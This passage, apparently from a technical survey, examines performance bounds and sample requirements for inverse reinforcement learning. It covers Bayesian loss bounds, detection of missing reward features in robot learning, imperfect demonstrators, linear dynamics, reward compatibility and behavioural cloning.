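A teacher who knows the true reward can measure the learner's loss, but a learner on its own has only recordings and a list of features. The earlier theorems cover every reward within the cap on the weights, including rewards that the recordings make very unlikely. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) instead bounds the loss over rewards that are plausible given the recordings. The bound applies to any policy, whether an algorithm learned it or a person wrote it, and it limits the policy's gap to the optimum rather than to the expert.

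### Sampling rewards that fit the recordings

The method assumes a linear reward with known features, and scales the weights so that their absolute values sum to 1. It also needs a model of the expert, which it takes from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, a method that Ramachandran and Amir published in 2007. In state s, the expert takes action a with probability

exp(c·Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(c·Q(s,b)), summed over all actions b,

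where Q(s,a) is the return from taking action a and then acting optimally. The parameter c measures the learner's trust in the expert. It plays the part of 1/β in the maximum entropy model, so at c = 0 the expert acts at random. Multiplying these probabilities over the recorded actions gives the likelihood of a weight vector. Before seeing any recordings, the learner considers all weight vectors equally probable, so the posterior distribution is proportional to the likelihood.

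To bound the loss of a given policy, the learner then does the following:

1. Draw weight vectors from the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each region of weight space in proportion to its probability.
2. For each sampled weight vector, compute the best possible return and subtract the return of the policy under evaluation.
3. Sort these gaps and report one near the top of the list.

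In the car example, the policy of staying in the slow lane has a gap of 0.9 under the hurried driver's weights, (0.2, −0.8). Its gap is 0 under (−0.6, −0.4), because those weights make the slow lane the best choice. If the driver never leaves the slow lane in the recordings, the posterior favours weights of the second kind, and most of the sampled gaps are zero.

Brown and Niekum aim to bound the 95% quantile of the gaps, the value that the gap stays below for 95% of the posterior. A single sampled gap falls below this quantile with probability 0.95, so 59 independent samples all do so with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. The largest of 59 gaps is therefore an upper bound on the quantile with slightly more than 95% confidence. For the 99% quantile, the same argument requires 299 samples.

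With more samples, the learner can report a gap further down the list, which gives a tighter bound. For N samples, a quantile level α and a confidence of 95%, the position counted from the smallest gap is

Nα + 1.645·√(Nα(1−α)) − ½, rounded up.

Brown and Niekum ran the random walk for 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100, and kept every 20th of the rest because neighbouring steps are too similar to count as independent. That leaves 495 samples, and for the 95% quantile the formula gives the 18th largest gap. The method takes a lot of computation, since each step of the walk requires solving a planning problem.

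### How much tighter the bound is

They tested the method on 200 random 9-by-9 grids with eight types of terrain, one feature per type and γ = 0.9. The expert was optimal, and the policy under evaluation came from Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm. The table compares the results with Syed and Schapire's theorem, which also covers that algorithm. All bounds hold with 95% confidence.

| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Held in |
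|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% quantile of sampled gaps | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% of grids |
| 99% quantile of sampled gaps | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire's theorem | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

(The caption presents the first two rows as the bounds themselves, but the text describes them as the average amount by which the bounds exceeded the true gap.)

Brown and Niekum calculate that the theorem would require 23,146 demonstrations to match the figure of 0.94 that their method reached with one. The returns of two policies in these grids can differ by at most 10, so a bound of 142.59 is uninformative. Bringing the theorem's bound below 10 would take about 200 demonstrations.

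The theorem holds for every reward within the cap, however the expert chooses actions. The sampled bound depends on the model of the expert and on the prior, and both suited the data in this test because Brown and Niekum drew the true weights from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior and set c to 100 for perfect demonstrations. When the expert instead took a random action 20% of the time, values of c up to 10 still gave accurate bounds, but with c = 50 the bound was often below the true gap. Setting c too high assumes the expert makes fewer mistakes than it does, so the method treats those mistakes as evidence about the reward. Brown and Niekum left the choice of c for a given expert to future work.

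The bound can also rank policies. In a driving simulator, the learner saw one demonstration of 100 steps, in which the car changed lanes at random but hit nothing and stayed on the road. Brown and Niekum compared three policies, none of which left the road. They also computed a worst-case bound for comparison, which is the largest difference on any single feature between the policy's total and the demonstration's.

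| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | 95% quantile bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Changes lanes at random, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last because that driver's preference for the right lane produces a larger difference in totals than the other drivers' collisions do. The sampled bound ranks the drivers correctly because its likelihood depends on the demonstrated actions, and steering around cars would make little sense if collisions didn't matter.

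### Confident and wrong

The posterior assigns zero probability to rewards outside the span of the features. If the true reward lies outside that span, the gaps under the sampled rewards may all be small even though the gap under the true reward is large.

This happens at the crossing, where no weighted sum of the original features (one for each light and a constant) is higher for the expert's two combinations than for the other two. The likelihood is therefore highest when the weights on the lights are zero and all the weight is on the constant. With c = 100, nearly all the sampled weights on the lights are within 0.04 of zero.

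Now evaluate a controller that always turns both lights green. Under every sampled reward, all controllers earn almost the same, so the method bounds this controller's gap at about 0.05. Its actual gap is 1, the largest possible. (The figure of 0.05 counts each distinct choice once, as Brown and Niekum's implementation does. If every recording counted, more recordings would make the bound even smaller.)

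Errors about the expert can have a similar effect. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, found that a learner tends to be overconfident if it overlooks some of the options the expert had. They point out that the learner can detect this error as soon as the expert makes a choice it had considered impossible, and they recommend falling back on a safe policy when that happens. A missing feature is harder to detect, because the learner considers every choice possible under every reward.

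### Input that no weights explain

In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) give the example of a person who pushes a robot arm away from her body. The robot has a feature for its height above the table but none for its distance from people. The push happens to lower the arm, so the robot infers that she wants it closer to the table.

A learner that only looks for the best-fitting weights will always find some, even if none fit well. To detect this, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, infer the trust parameter c together with the weights. They work with costs, so the probability of a demonstrated movement x is proportional to exp(−c·w·Φ(x)), where Φ(x) contains the movement's feature totals. They fix the length of the weight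 vector at 1, because otherwise doubling the weights and halving c would give the same predictions. If some weights explain the person's input well, the posterior probability is highest for those weights combined with a high c. If no weights explain it well, the inferred c is low for all of them, and the robot can stop and ask the person what they meant.

At the crossing, this check detects the problem that the previous method missed. With the constant left out, since it can't affect any choice, the recordings are most likely at c = 0 for every weight vector of length 1. The learner therefore concludes that its features explain nothing about the expert. But it would conclude the same about a controller that tosses a separate coin for each light, because the feature totals are the same. A low c thus means either that a feature is missing or that the person is acting at random.

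Bobu and colleagues tested the idea with 12 people, who guided a seven-jointed robot arm from a shelf to a table, past a laptop, while it held a cup of coffee. The robot had features for speed, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. To make the computation feasible, it compared each demonstration with 1,500 sampled movements and considered only a grid of values for w and c.

- When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to the right weights with high confidence. With all 12 together, the most probable c fell from about 100 to about 1, because two people had come too close to the laptop.
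- When they tried to keep the cup away from their own body, for which the robot had no feature, c was low for all weights.
- From a different starting position, some of the movements that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. The robot inferred from these, with high confidence, that the laptop was what mattered.
- When they tried to keep the cup near the table, most people lowered it gradually, although the robot's feature favours lowering it at once. A single demonstration therefore gave no clear answer, but all 12 together identified the right weights.

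The third case is the most serious, because the robot has no sign that a feature is missing when that feature rises and falls with a known one. Demonstrations from other starting positions can separate the two. With all 12 demonstrations from that position, some of which passed close to the laptop, the robot's confidence fell, though it still favoured the laptop as the explanation. Bobu and colleagues expect such false explanations to become more common as the robot's set of possible rewards grows, since a larger set can explain more inputs.

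### Learning less from a puzzling push

A robot that responds to pushes while moving has no time to compare every combination of w and c. Bobu and colleagues estimate c from how efficient the push was:

ĉ = n / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here u is the push, n is the number of dimensions it can vary in, and u* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount. (The 2020 version also multiplies the denominator by a constant for the effort of pushing.) If the person wanted to change a feature that the robot knows, u should be close to u*.

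Suppose the robot's only feature is the height of its arm, and a person pushes the arm with a force of 3 sideways and 1 down. The push has a squared length of 10. Pushing straight down with a force of 1 would have lowered the arm just as much, so ĉ = 2/(2 × (10 − 1)) = 0.11. A push of 0.3 sideways and 1 down gives ĉ = 2/(2 × 0.09) = 11. The much lower ĉ for the first push suggests that the person probably wanted something other than a lower arm.

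The robot then changes its weights by

w_new = w − α·p·(Φ(pushed movement) − Φ(planned movement)),

where α is a step size and p is the probability that the push concerned a feature it knows. The usual rule sets p to 1. To estimate p, Bobu and colleagues collected pushes from 12 people whom they had told which feature to correct, and compared the values of ĉ when the robot did and didn't have that feature. The values were significantly higher when it did (p-value 0.0017) and close to zero when it didn't.

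Another 12 people then corrected the robot as it carried a cup either too high above the table or at the wrong angle. Each person tried the usual rule and the new one without knowing how either worked. The main measure was how far the features of the robot's movement were from those of the correct movement.

| | Robot has the feature | Robot lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the new rule compared with the usual one | no significant difference (p = 0.9991) | lower (p = 0.001) |
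| Length of the path that the weights took during learning | no significant difference | shorter (p = 0.0025) |

In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the new rule (p = 0.0046), but their ratings of whether the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted didn't differ significantly. The rule can keep a robot from learning the wrong thing, but a robot with no feature for the cup's angle still can't learn to hold the cup upright. The study was small, and because the experimenters showed participants the movement to teach, it didn't test how well the rule works when people have their own preferences or change their minds.

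### Teaching the missing feature

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) argue in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* that a robot that notices a missing feature should ask a person to teach it that feature, rather than ask for full demonstrations and fit a neural network to the raw states. The person guides the robot's arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to well away from it. The robot learns a function of the raw state from these movements and adds it to its features. The reward is still a weighted sum of features, with one more weight to learn.

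The method learns a lot from each movement because the feature changes in only one direction along it. If the robot records 20 states during the movement, their order gives 190 pairwise comparisons. A full demonstration mixes the effects of all the features, so the robot first has to work out which feature explains which part of the demonstration.

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues found, in experiments with a seven-jointed arm and a user study in simulation, that their method needed less data than the neural reward and produced a reward that generalised better. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to cases where the robot starts without the features it needs. The person teaches each feature separately before demonstrating the whole task. Participants taught good features and found the procedure intuitive.

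Adding a feature this way can lower the teaching risk, as in the last section, but nobody has to know the true weights. The person must know which consideration the robot is missing and be able to show it in isolation. Distance from a laptop is easy to demonstrate by moving an arm, but two green lights at once would be harder.

The order of the states also doesn't determine how far apart their feature values are. Distance and squared distance both increase as the arm moves away from the laptop, but a reward that is linear in one is not linear in the other. If the learned feature is off by at most η in every state and its true weight is w, the reward is off by at most |w|η. With a weight of 0.5 and an error of 0.02, the representation error can be 0.01, which allowed a loss of 2 in the earlier example with γ = 0.99. A learned feature can therefore greatly reduce the part of the loss bound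 that comes from representation error, but not eliminate it.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

Kim and colleagues give the reward a separate value for each state-action pair, with all values nonnegative and summing to 1. They need neither a list of features nor a probabilistic model of the expert. Instead of the trust parameter, they use the first section's declared limits on how far each demonstrator is from optimal. Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of rewards that satisfy all the limits, but never enlarge it.

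Their two main theorems concern the policy that is truly best, which no demonstrator needs to follow. They bound how far this policy can fall short of the optimum under any reward left in the set. The first bound is

‖d − d*‖₁ + ε,

where d is the average occupancy measure of some mix of the demonstrators, d* is that of the best policy, and ε is the average of the limits with the same mixing probabilities. It is small if some mix of the demonstrators comes close to the best policy and their limits are low.

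The second theorem also applies when every demonstrator is far from optimal, provided that together they rule out the wrong rewards. For every reward under which the best policy does badly, some demonstrator must be close to the declared limit under a correct reward and exceed it under the wrong one. An analyst can't check this condition directly because it depends on the best policy, which is unknown.

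Both theorems bound the best policy's loss under the inferred rewards, not the learner's loss under the true reward. A constant reward, for example, satisfies every limit and makes the best policy optimal, but a learner that optimised it could end up with any policy. A learner that copies a demonstrator exactly does have a guarantee, since it falls short of the optimum by at most that demonstrator's limit. To do better, it has to pick a good reward from the inferred rewards.

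Picking one reward from the set requires more information. For example, a route might have two junctions, each with a good road and a bad one. One driver takes the good road only at the first junction and the other only at the second, so each loses an amount L. If the limit is L for both drivers, the set contains both the true reward and its mirror image, which swaps the values of the good and bad roads, because each driver loses L under either reward. Under the mirror image, a driver who takes the good road at both junctions loses 2L.

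Kim and colleagues choose the reward that maximises the difference between the demonstrators' average return and that of a baseline policy known to be much worse. If the baseline takes the bad road at both junctions, this rule rejects the mirror-image reward, under which the baseline would be the best policy. A baseline that picks roads at random would not help, because it takes each road as often as the two drivers do on average. As with Syed and Schapire's feature signs, a learner that improves on its demonstrators relies on information beyond the demonstrations.

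In the first experiment, an agent crosses a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, some of which are useful shortcuts. Demonstrators correctly use the portals they know and ignore the rest. The table shows how far the best policy under each method's selected reward falls short, averaged over 20 maps.

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Declared limits | 0.428 | 0.002 |
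| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Declared limits | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the second case, each demonstrator knows at most one portal, but together they know all 20. The maximum entropy method barely improves because it fits the average behaviour, and nearly all the demonstrators make the same mistake at each portal. The theorems cover the worst reward left in the set, while the table gives results for only one selected reward, so the selection rule may account for part of the improvement.

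The second experiment used a small language model that solves arithmetic problems by calling five tools. Each of the five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. Kim and colleagues measured how often the learned model scored a correct answer above one with a single mistake. The rate rose from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with all five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, below the 50% that a constant reward would get.

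All of this depends on the declared limits. If they are too low, they exclude the true reward, and the analyst won't see a contradiction, because a constant reward always satisfies them. If they are too high, the set remains large and uninformative. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. The limits then become tuning parameters, so the assumption behind the theorems may no longer hold.

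## Demonstrations and computation needed in large state spaces (2021 to 2026)

Most of the examples so far have had few enough states to list. But a car's cameras can produce more different images than any table could hold, and a learner that treats each image as a state will almost never see the same state twice. Abbeel and Ng's theorem already bounds the number of demonstrations needed in this case. However, learning the dynamics and planning take a lot of computation in a large state space, and a linear reward does little to reduce it.

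### Linear rewards and linear dynamics

Many recent theorems therefore assume that the environment is linear too. In a linear Markov decision process, as Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) define it in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, a known list of k features describes each state-action pair, and both the reward and the transition probabilities are weighted sums of those features:

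R(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) and P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)·ν(s′).

Here ν(s′) is a list of k unknown numbers for each possible next state s′. For example, suppose every manoeuvre leads into either free-flowing or congested traffic, and each kind of traffic has its own fixed distribution over next states. The two features of a manoeuvre are then its probabilities of leading into each kind of traffic, and nothing else about it affects the next state.

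This makes values linear as well. For any value function V, the expected value of the next state is φ(s,a)·u, where u is the sum of ν(s′)V(s′) over next states. If V is the value function of a given policy, the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following that policy is φ(s,a)·(w + u). A learner can estimate the k numbers in w + u by regression on observed transitions, and the same numbers apply in states it has never visited.

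Abbeel and Ng's grid shows how much stronger this assumption is than assuming a linear reward. Its 64 region features describe the reward perfectly. If they also described the dynamics, every cell in a region would lead to the same distribution over next cells, whichever way the agent moved. A linear description of the grid's dynamics needs at least 16,384 features, one per cell, because k features can only produce a transition table of rank at most k, and this table has rank 16,384. Lazzati and colleagues consider the assumptions too strong to hold consistently in real applications.

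*Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a different kind of linear dynamics. Its features describe each combination of state, action and next state, so that P(s′|s,a) = θ·φ(s,a,s′), and the learner only has to estimate the weights θ. The grid needs only two features. The first, with weight 0.7, is 1 if s′ is the cell the agent tried to enter and 0 otherwise. The second, with weight 0.3, is the probability of reaching s′ by a random move. A task that easily fits one paper's definition of linear dynamics can therefore barely fit the other's.

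### Replacing the planner with a simulator

Another approach assumes nothing about the dynamics and restricts the policies instead. Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021), in *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, keep Syed and Schapire's class of weighted averages, written as costs. The learner doesn't know the transition probabilities but has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. Kamoutsi and colleagues turn the linear program over occupancy measures into a game, in which the learner chooses x to minimise, and an opponent chooses u and w to maximise,

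Σ (x(s,a) − x_E(s,a)) · (c_w(s,a) + (γE[u(s′)] − u(s))/(1−γ)).

Here x and x_E are the occupancy measures of the learner and the expert, scaled to sum to 1, and c_w is the cost with weights w. The function u has one value per state and keeps x consistent. If the visits to every state match the visits that flow into it, the terms in u cancel. Otherwise, the opponent can use u to increase the learner's loss.

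Both x and u still have at least one entry per state. Kamoutsi and colleagues therefore build x as a mixture of n known distributions over state-action pairs, and u as a weighted sum of a few known functions of the state. Each round makes three calls to the simulator and a small update to three lists of weights, without solving a planning problem.

Their theorem needs

m = 8 log(4k/δ)/ε²

expert trajectories to keep the learner's cost within ε of the expert's, apart from an approximation error, with probability at least 1 − δ. In this formula ε is the gap multiplied by 1 − γ. For the earlier example (64 features, γ = 0.99, a gap of 10 and 95% confidence), ε is 0.1 and m is about 6,800, roughly half of what MWAL's theorem requires. Each trajectory needs only 300 steps.

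The method requires far more simulation than expert demonstration. The number of rounds is of order β²n log(1/δ)/((1−γ)²ε²), where β ≥ 2 is an upper bound on the size of u. With β = 2 and 100 known distributions, this is more than a billion rounds, not counting the constant factor.

The approximation error is at most 2/(1−γ) times the sum of two terms. One is β times the distance between the ideal occupancy measure and the nearest available mix, and the other is the error in approximating a value function. In the example, a distance of 0.001 allows a loss of 0.4, four times the target ε. The value function is that of the policy the algorithm returns, so the designer can't check in advance that the chosen functions approximate it well. A stronger condition on these functions removes that difficulty, but they must still approximate the value function of an optimal solution. To avoid any dependence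 on the number of states, the designer therefore has to supply good features for the costs, the policies and the values. For the policies, Kamoutsi and colleagues suggest using the occupancy measures of several cheaper, suboptimal experts. Their experiments cover only a simple tabular problem.

*Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* (Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros, 2022) gives a related method that needs no opponent. It minimises the sum of the absolute differences between the learner's and the expert's feature totals, plus a penalty for inconsistent visits. Each step samples one state and one state-action pair to estimate how the penalty changes. But it must also add up contributions from all the state-action pairs that can lead to the sampled state, so the method needs the transition probabilities and not just a simulator.

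### Learning the dynamics by practising

A learner without a simulator has to explore by acting. Shani and colleagues' online apprenticeship learning does so without solving a full planning problem in every round. The policy and the reward weights both change a little after each episode. The usual measure of success for such a method is its regret over T episodes:

Regret = max over rewards in the class of Σ over episodes of [V(expert) − V(policy used in that episode)].

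The regret uses the same reward for every episode, the worst one in hindsight. Dividing the regret by T gives the worst-case gap between the expert and an equal mix of the T policies.

Shani and colleagues proved their bound for tabular problems. Liu and colleagues extend the idea to large state spaces, with linear rewards and their version of linear dynamics. Each episode of their algorithm has four steps:

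1. Raise the probability of actions with high estimated values.
2. Run the new policy once.
3. Update the estimates of the dynamics and the values, adding a bonus to the values of state-action pairs about which the learner knows little.
4. Move the reward weights towards the expert's average features and away from the features of the latest run.

Up to constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

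H²k^{3/2}√T + T·H^{3/2}·k/√m,

where H is the number of steps in an episode, k the number of features, T the number of episodes and m the number of expert recordings. (Liu and colleagues write d, K and N₁ for k, T and m.) The first term is the price of exploration. It grows more slowly than T, so its contribution to the average gap shrinks towards zero. The second term grows in proportion to T, so its contribution to the average gap stays at H^{3/2}k/√m however long the learner practises. It comes from estimating the expert's feature totals from a finite sample, and only more recordings reduce it.

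With k = 64 features and 100 steps per episode, rewards in this class can be as large as √k = 8, so the largest possible return is 800. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing each term of the average gap to 80, a tenth of that return, takes about 4 billion episodes and 640,000 recordings.

The figure for recordings is probably far too high. Liu and colleagues limit each feature vector to length 1, and the average of m such vectors is typically within 1/√m of the true mean. With weights of length up to √k at each of the H steps, the error in the expert's return is then about H√k/√m, smaller than the theorem's term by a factor of √(Hk) = 80. At 95% confidence, this gives about 1,200 recordings. The error would still not depend on T, so reducing it would still take more recordings, though probably fewer than the theorem implies.

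For tabular problems with S states, A actions and rewards of at most 1, Shani and colleagues' bound on the average gap contains a term of order H^{3/2}√(SA)/√m. When rewards are scaled to the same maximum, the corresponding term in Liu and colleagues' bound for linear rewards is H^{3/2}√k/√m. The number of features, k, replaces the number of state-action pairs, SA, which on the grid would cut the required recordings by a factor of 65,536/64 = 1,024.

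Sometimes exploring is too dangerous or expensive. Liu and colleagues' second algorithm uses a fixed set of additional recordings, which need not come from an expert, to learn the dynamics. Instead of adding a bonus for uncertainty, it subtracts one, which keeps the learner away from actions that the recordings cover poorly. If they cover the expert's behaviour well, the gap to the expert is of order

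H²k/√T + H²k^{3/2}/√n + H^{3/2}k/√m,

where n is the number of additional recordings and T now counts rounds of computation. If they don't, part of the gap remains regardless of how much the learner computes.

### One unseen state can change the whole set of rewards

All of these methods aim for a good policy. An analyst who wants the reward itself might instead look for every reward that explains the expert's behavior, which Lazzati and colleagues call the feasible set. They prove that learning this set takes more samples as the number of states grows, even in a linear Markov decision process. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) use a small example in *Reward Compatibility* to show why.

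Even when the reward is linear in a single feature, finding all the rewards that explain an expert's behaviour can require observing the expert in every state. For example, a task might last one step, start in any of S states and offer two actions. The feature is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, so the first action's reward is the same weight w in every state. If the expert always takes the first action, every w from 0 to 1 explains the behaviour. If the expert takes the second action in just one state, that state requires w ≤ 0 and the others require w ≥ 0, so only w = 0 explains the behaviour. A learner that hasn't seen the expert act in that state can't tell these two cases apart, so it needs at least S observations, even if it can choose which states to observe.

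Using few features reduces the data needed elsewhere, but it causes the difficulty here because states share a weight. A single odd action then rules out every reward but zero, whereas with a separate reward in each state it would change only that state's reward. If the analyst already knows the expert's action in every state, on the order of H⁵k²/ε² episodes of exploration are enough to estimate the set of compatible rewards, but a large state space makes this knowledge unavailable.

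In 2025, Lazzati and colleagues extended the result to experts whose shortfall lies within a declared range. In the example, however, the learner needs to check every state only if the set must be computed very precisely. Suppose there are a million equally likely states and the analyst allows a shortfall of up to 0.1. If the expert always takes the first action, the set contains every w from −0.1 to 1. If the expert takes the other action in one state, the lower end moves to −0.1000001 and the upper end stays at 1.

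### Reward compatibility

The extreme sensitivity comes from asking whether the expert is exactly optimal. With a million equally likely states and one exception, the expert falls short of the optimum under w = 1 by only one millionth. Lazzati and colleagues therefore measure how badly a reward r fits:

C(r) = V_r(best policy) − V_r(expert),

where both returns use r itself. The feasible set contains the rewards with C(r) = 0. The new task is to decide, for any given reward, whether C(r) is at most some threshold Δ.

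Suppose an expert chooses a muffin over cake and soup, and the true rewards are 1 for the muffin, 0.99 for the cake and −1 for the soup. A candidate reward that swaps the values of the muffin and the cake has C = 0.01, while one that assigns 1 to the soup and −1 to the other two has C = 2. The feasible set excludes both, though the first is nearly right.

The CATY-IRL algorithm first explores the environment without a reward, so that it can later estimate the best possible return under any candidate reward r. It then estimates the expert's return under r from the recordings. The difference between the two is its estimate of C(r), and it accepts r if this estimate is no greater than a threshold. With high probability, the estimates for all candidate rewards are simultaneously within ε of the true values. In that case, with the threshold set to ε, the algorithm accepts every reward in the feasible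 set and no reward with C(r) above 2ε.

The table shows how the data requirements grow in the three settings that Lazzati and colleagues analyse, when the reward may be any in the class. It leaves out logarithmic factors and the dependence on the failure probability.

| What is linear | Expert recordings | Exploration episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reward nor dynamics | H³SA/ε² | H³S²A/ε² |
| Reward only | H³k/ε² | H³S²A/ε² |
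| Reward and dynamics | H³k/ε² | H⁵k²/ε² |

A linear reward reduces the number of demonstrations needed, and linear dynamics reduce the amount of exploration needed. Lazzati and colleagues prove that without structure in the dynamics, testing even a single reward can take on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes, where S is the number of states. In that setting, neither a better algorithm nor a smaller class of rewards can remove the dependence on S. Kamoutsi and colleagues' bound avoids this dependence only because their learner has a simulator, considers a restricted set of policies and accepts an approximation error.

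We can infer little from compatibility about how well a policy trained on the accepted reward will perform. In the muffin example, a reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup also has C = 0.01. A learner trained on the swapped reward eats the cake and loses 0.01 of true reward, but one trained on this reward eats the soup and loses 2. The zero reward has C = 0 and gives the learner no guidance. As Lazzati and colleagues explain, a low C(r) means only that the expert's policy is nearly optimal under r. Other policies may be too, and the recordings contain no information about how good those are.

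The definition implies that training on an accepted reward has little benefit. The trained policy can outperform the expert by at most Δ under that reward, but under the true reward it may do worse than the expert by as much as 2H, the largest possible difference when rewards lie between −1 and 1. Feature matching has a guarantee because it compares the learner with the expert under every reward in the class, not just one. Compatibility is better suited to testing a reward that someone has already proposed, since a high C(r) is good evidence against that reward if the expert is close to optimal.

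A learner that can't explore needs a more cautious definition, because several environments may be consistent with its recordings. The 2025 paper provides one for tabular problems and leaves the linear case open. The 2024 paper contains no experiments, so it is unknown how many episodes the method needs in practice.

### Assuming a simple policy instead

All the results above restrict the reward. Behavioural cloning instead restricts the expert's policy and learns it directly with a classifier, so it needs no reward features, planner or practice in the environment. *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* (Syed and Schapire, 2010) shows that if the classifier's error rate is ε, the learner's performance falls short of the expert's by at most order √ε for a fixed task length. The bound improves to order ε if the expert is close to optimal.

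Its weakness is that errors build up over time. Suppose a classifier is trained on recordings of a driver who always keeps to the slow lane, and it drifts onto the verge on 0.1% of moves. The recordings never show the verge, so the classifier hasn't learned how to leave it and stays there. The car spends an average of 4.9 steps on the verge over 100 steps, and 18.8 over 200, nearly four times as many. A learner that practises on the road can detect that its off-road total is too high and learn to steer back. If it still drifts as often but returns at the next step, it spends about 0.1 steps on the verge over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200.

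*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy et al., 2021) gives a general account of this difference. It describes imitation as matching the averages, or moments, of a class of functions. Feature matching is the case in which these functions are rewards. If the learner practises in the environment and matches every reward in the class to within ε per step, the gap grows in proportion to εH. Copying actions from recordings alone corresponds to matching action values in the states the expert visited, and the gap can then grow with εH². A learner that can ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches itself falls between the two, depending on how much reward a single mistake would lose before the expert could recover from it.

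The two assumptions also leave different numbers of candidates to choose from. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, learning a classifier with error rate ε takes about log(number of candidate policies)/ε recorded decisions. The grid has 16,384 states and four actions, so there are 4^16,384 such policies, and the logarithm is about 22,700. For a million candidate rewards, the logarithm is about 14. A linear class with k weights contains infinitely many rewards, but rounding each weight to a multiple of ε leaves roughly (1/ε)^k, and the logarithm is then about k·log(1/ε).

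If the expert is optimal and each reward has only one optimal policy, a small reward class implies an equally small policy class. If a reward can have several optimal policies, the policy class can be much larger. For example, if each of 1,000 questions has two correct answers, a single reward that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one has 2^1,000 optimal ways of answering all the questions. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) studies this problem for learners that see one correct answer to each training question. It argues that assuming a small reward class is weaker than assuming a small policy class. Under the weaker assumption, choosing the policy that makes the recorded answers most probable can fail, but another method learns from a number of examples that grows logarithmically with the number of candidate rewards.

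A simple weighting rule shows why a logarithm can be enough. The learner starts with a weight of 1 on every candidate reward. For each question, it gives the answer accepted by the candidates with the largest total weight, then sees the expert's answer. It discards the candidates that reject the expert's answer and doubles the weight of those that accept the expert's answer but reject the learner's.

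The total weight never rises. The learner chose the answer with the most support, so the candidates that accept only its answer weigh at least as much as those that accept only the expert's. Discarding the first group therefore removes at least as much weight as doubling the second adds. The true reward is never discarded, and its weight doubles whenever the learner is wrong. Since its weight can't exceed the total, the learner makes at most log₂(number of candidates) mistakes. With a million candidates, the limit is 19 mistakes, however many questions there are and however the expert chooses among correct answers, even though the learner never finds out which of its answers were wrong.

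This argument assumes that the expert is always correct and that answers don't affect later questions. The method also has to keep a weight for every candidate, so it can require a lot of computation even when it needs few examples.

### Experts that the learner cannot copy

Assuming a small policy class does harm when the expert's policy is outside it, for instance because a robot lacks the expert's eyesight or strength. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) argues that a learner that can't match the expert has to make some mistakes and needs to practise in the environment to find out which are serious.

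Some inverse reinforcement learning algorithms limit practice by starting the learner in states that the expert visited, instead of having it explore the whole environment. They then improve its policy locally. The 2025 paper proves that this keeps errors from building up if, roughly, the learner's policy class always contains policies that improve on the current one nearly as much as unrestricted policies could, whatever reward the algorithm is using.

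Starting practice only from the expert's states can still be a poor choice. Suppose an expert drives over a narrow mountain pass, but the learner steers too imprecisely to stay on it. The learner's best route goes through the valley, which the recordings don't cover. If it practises only on the pass, it gets better at a route it should avoid. The paper therefore recommends also starting practice from states that good policies within the learner's reach would visit. Its experiments find such states using additional recordings, which somebody has to provide because the expert's own demonstrations may not include them.
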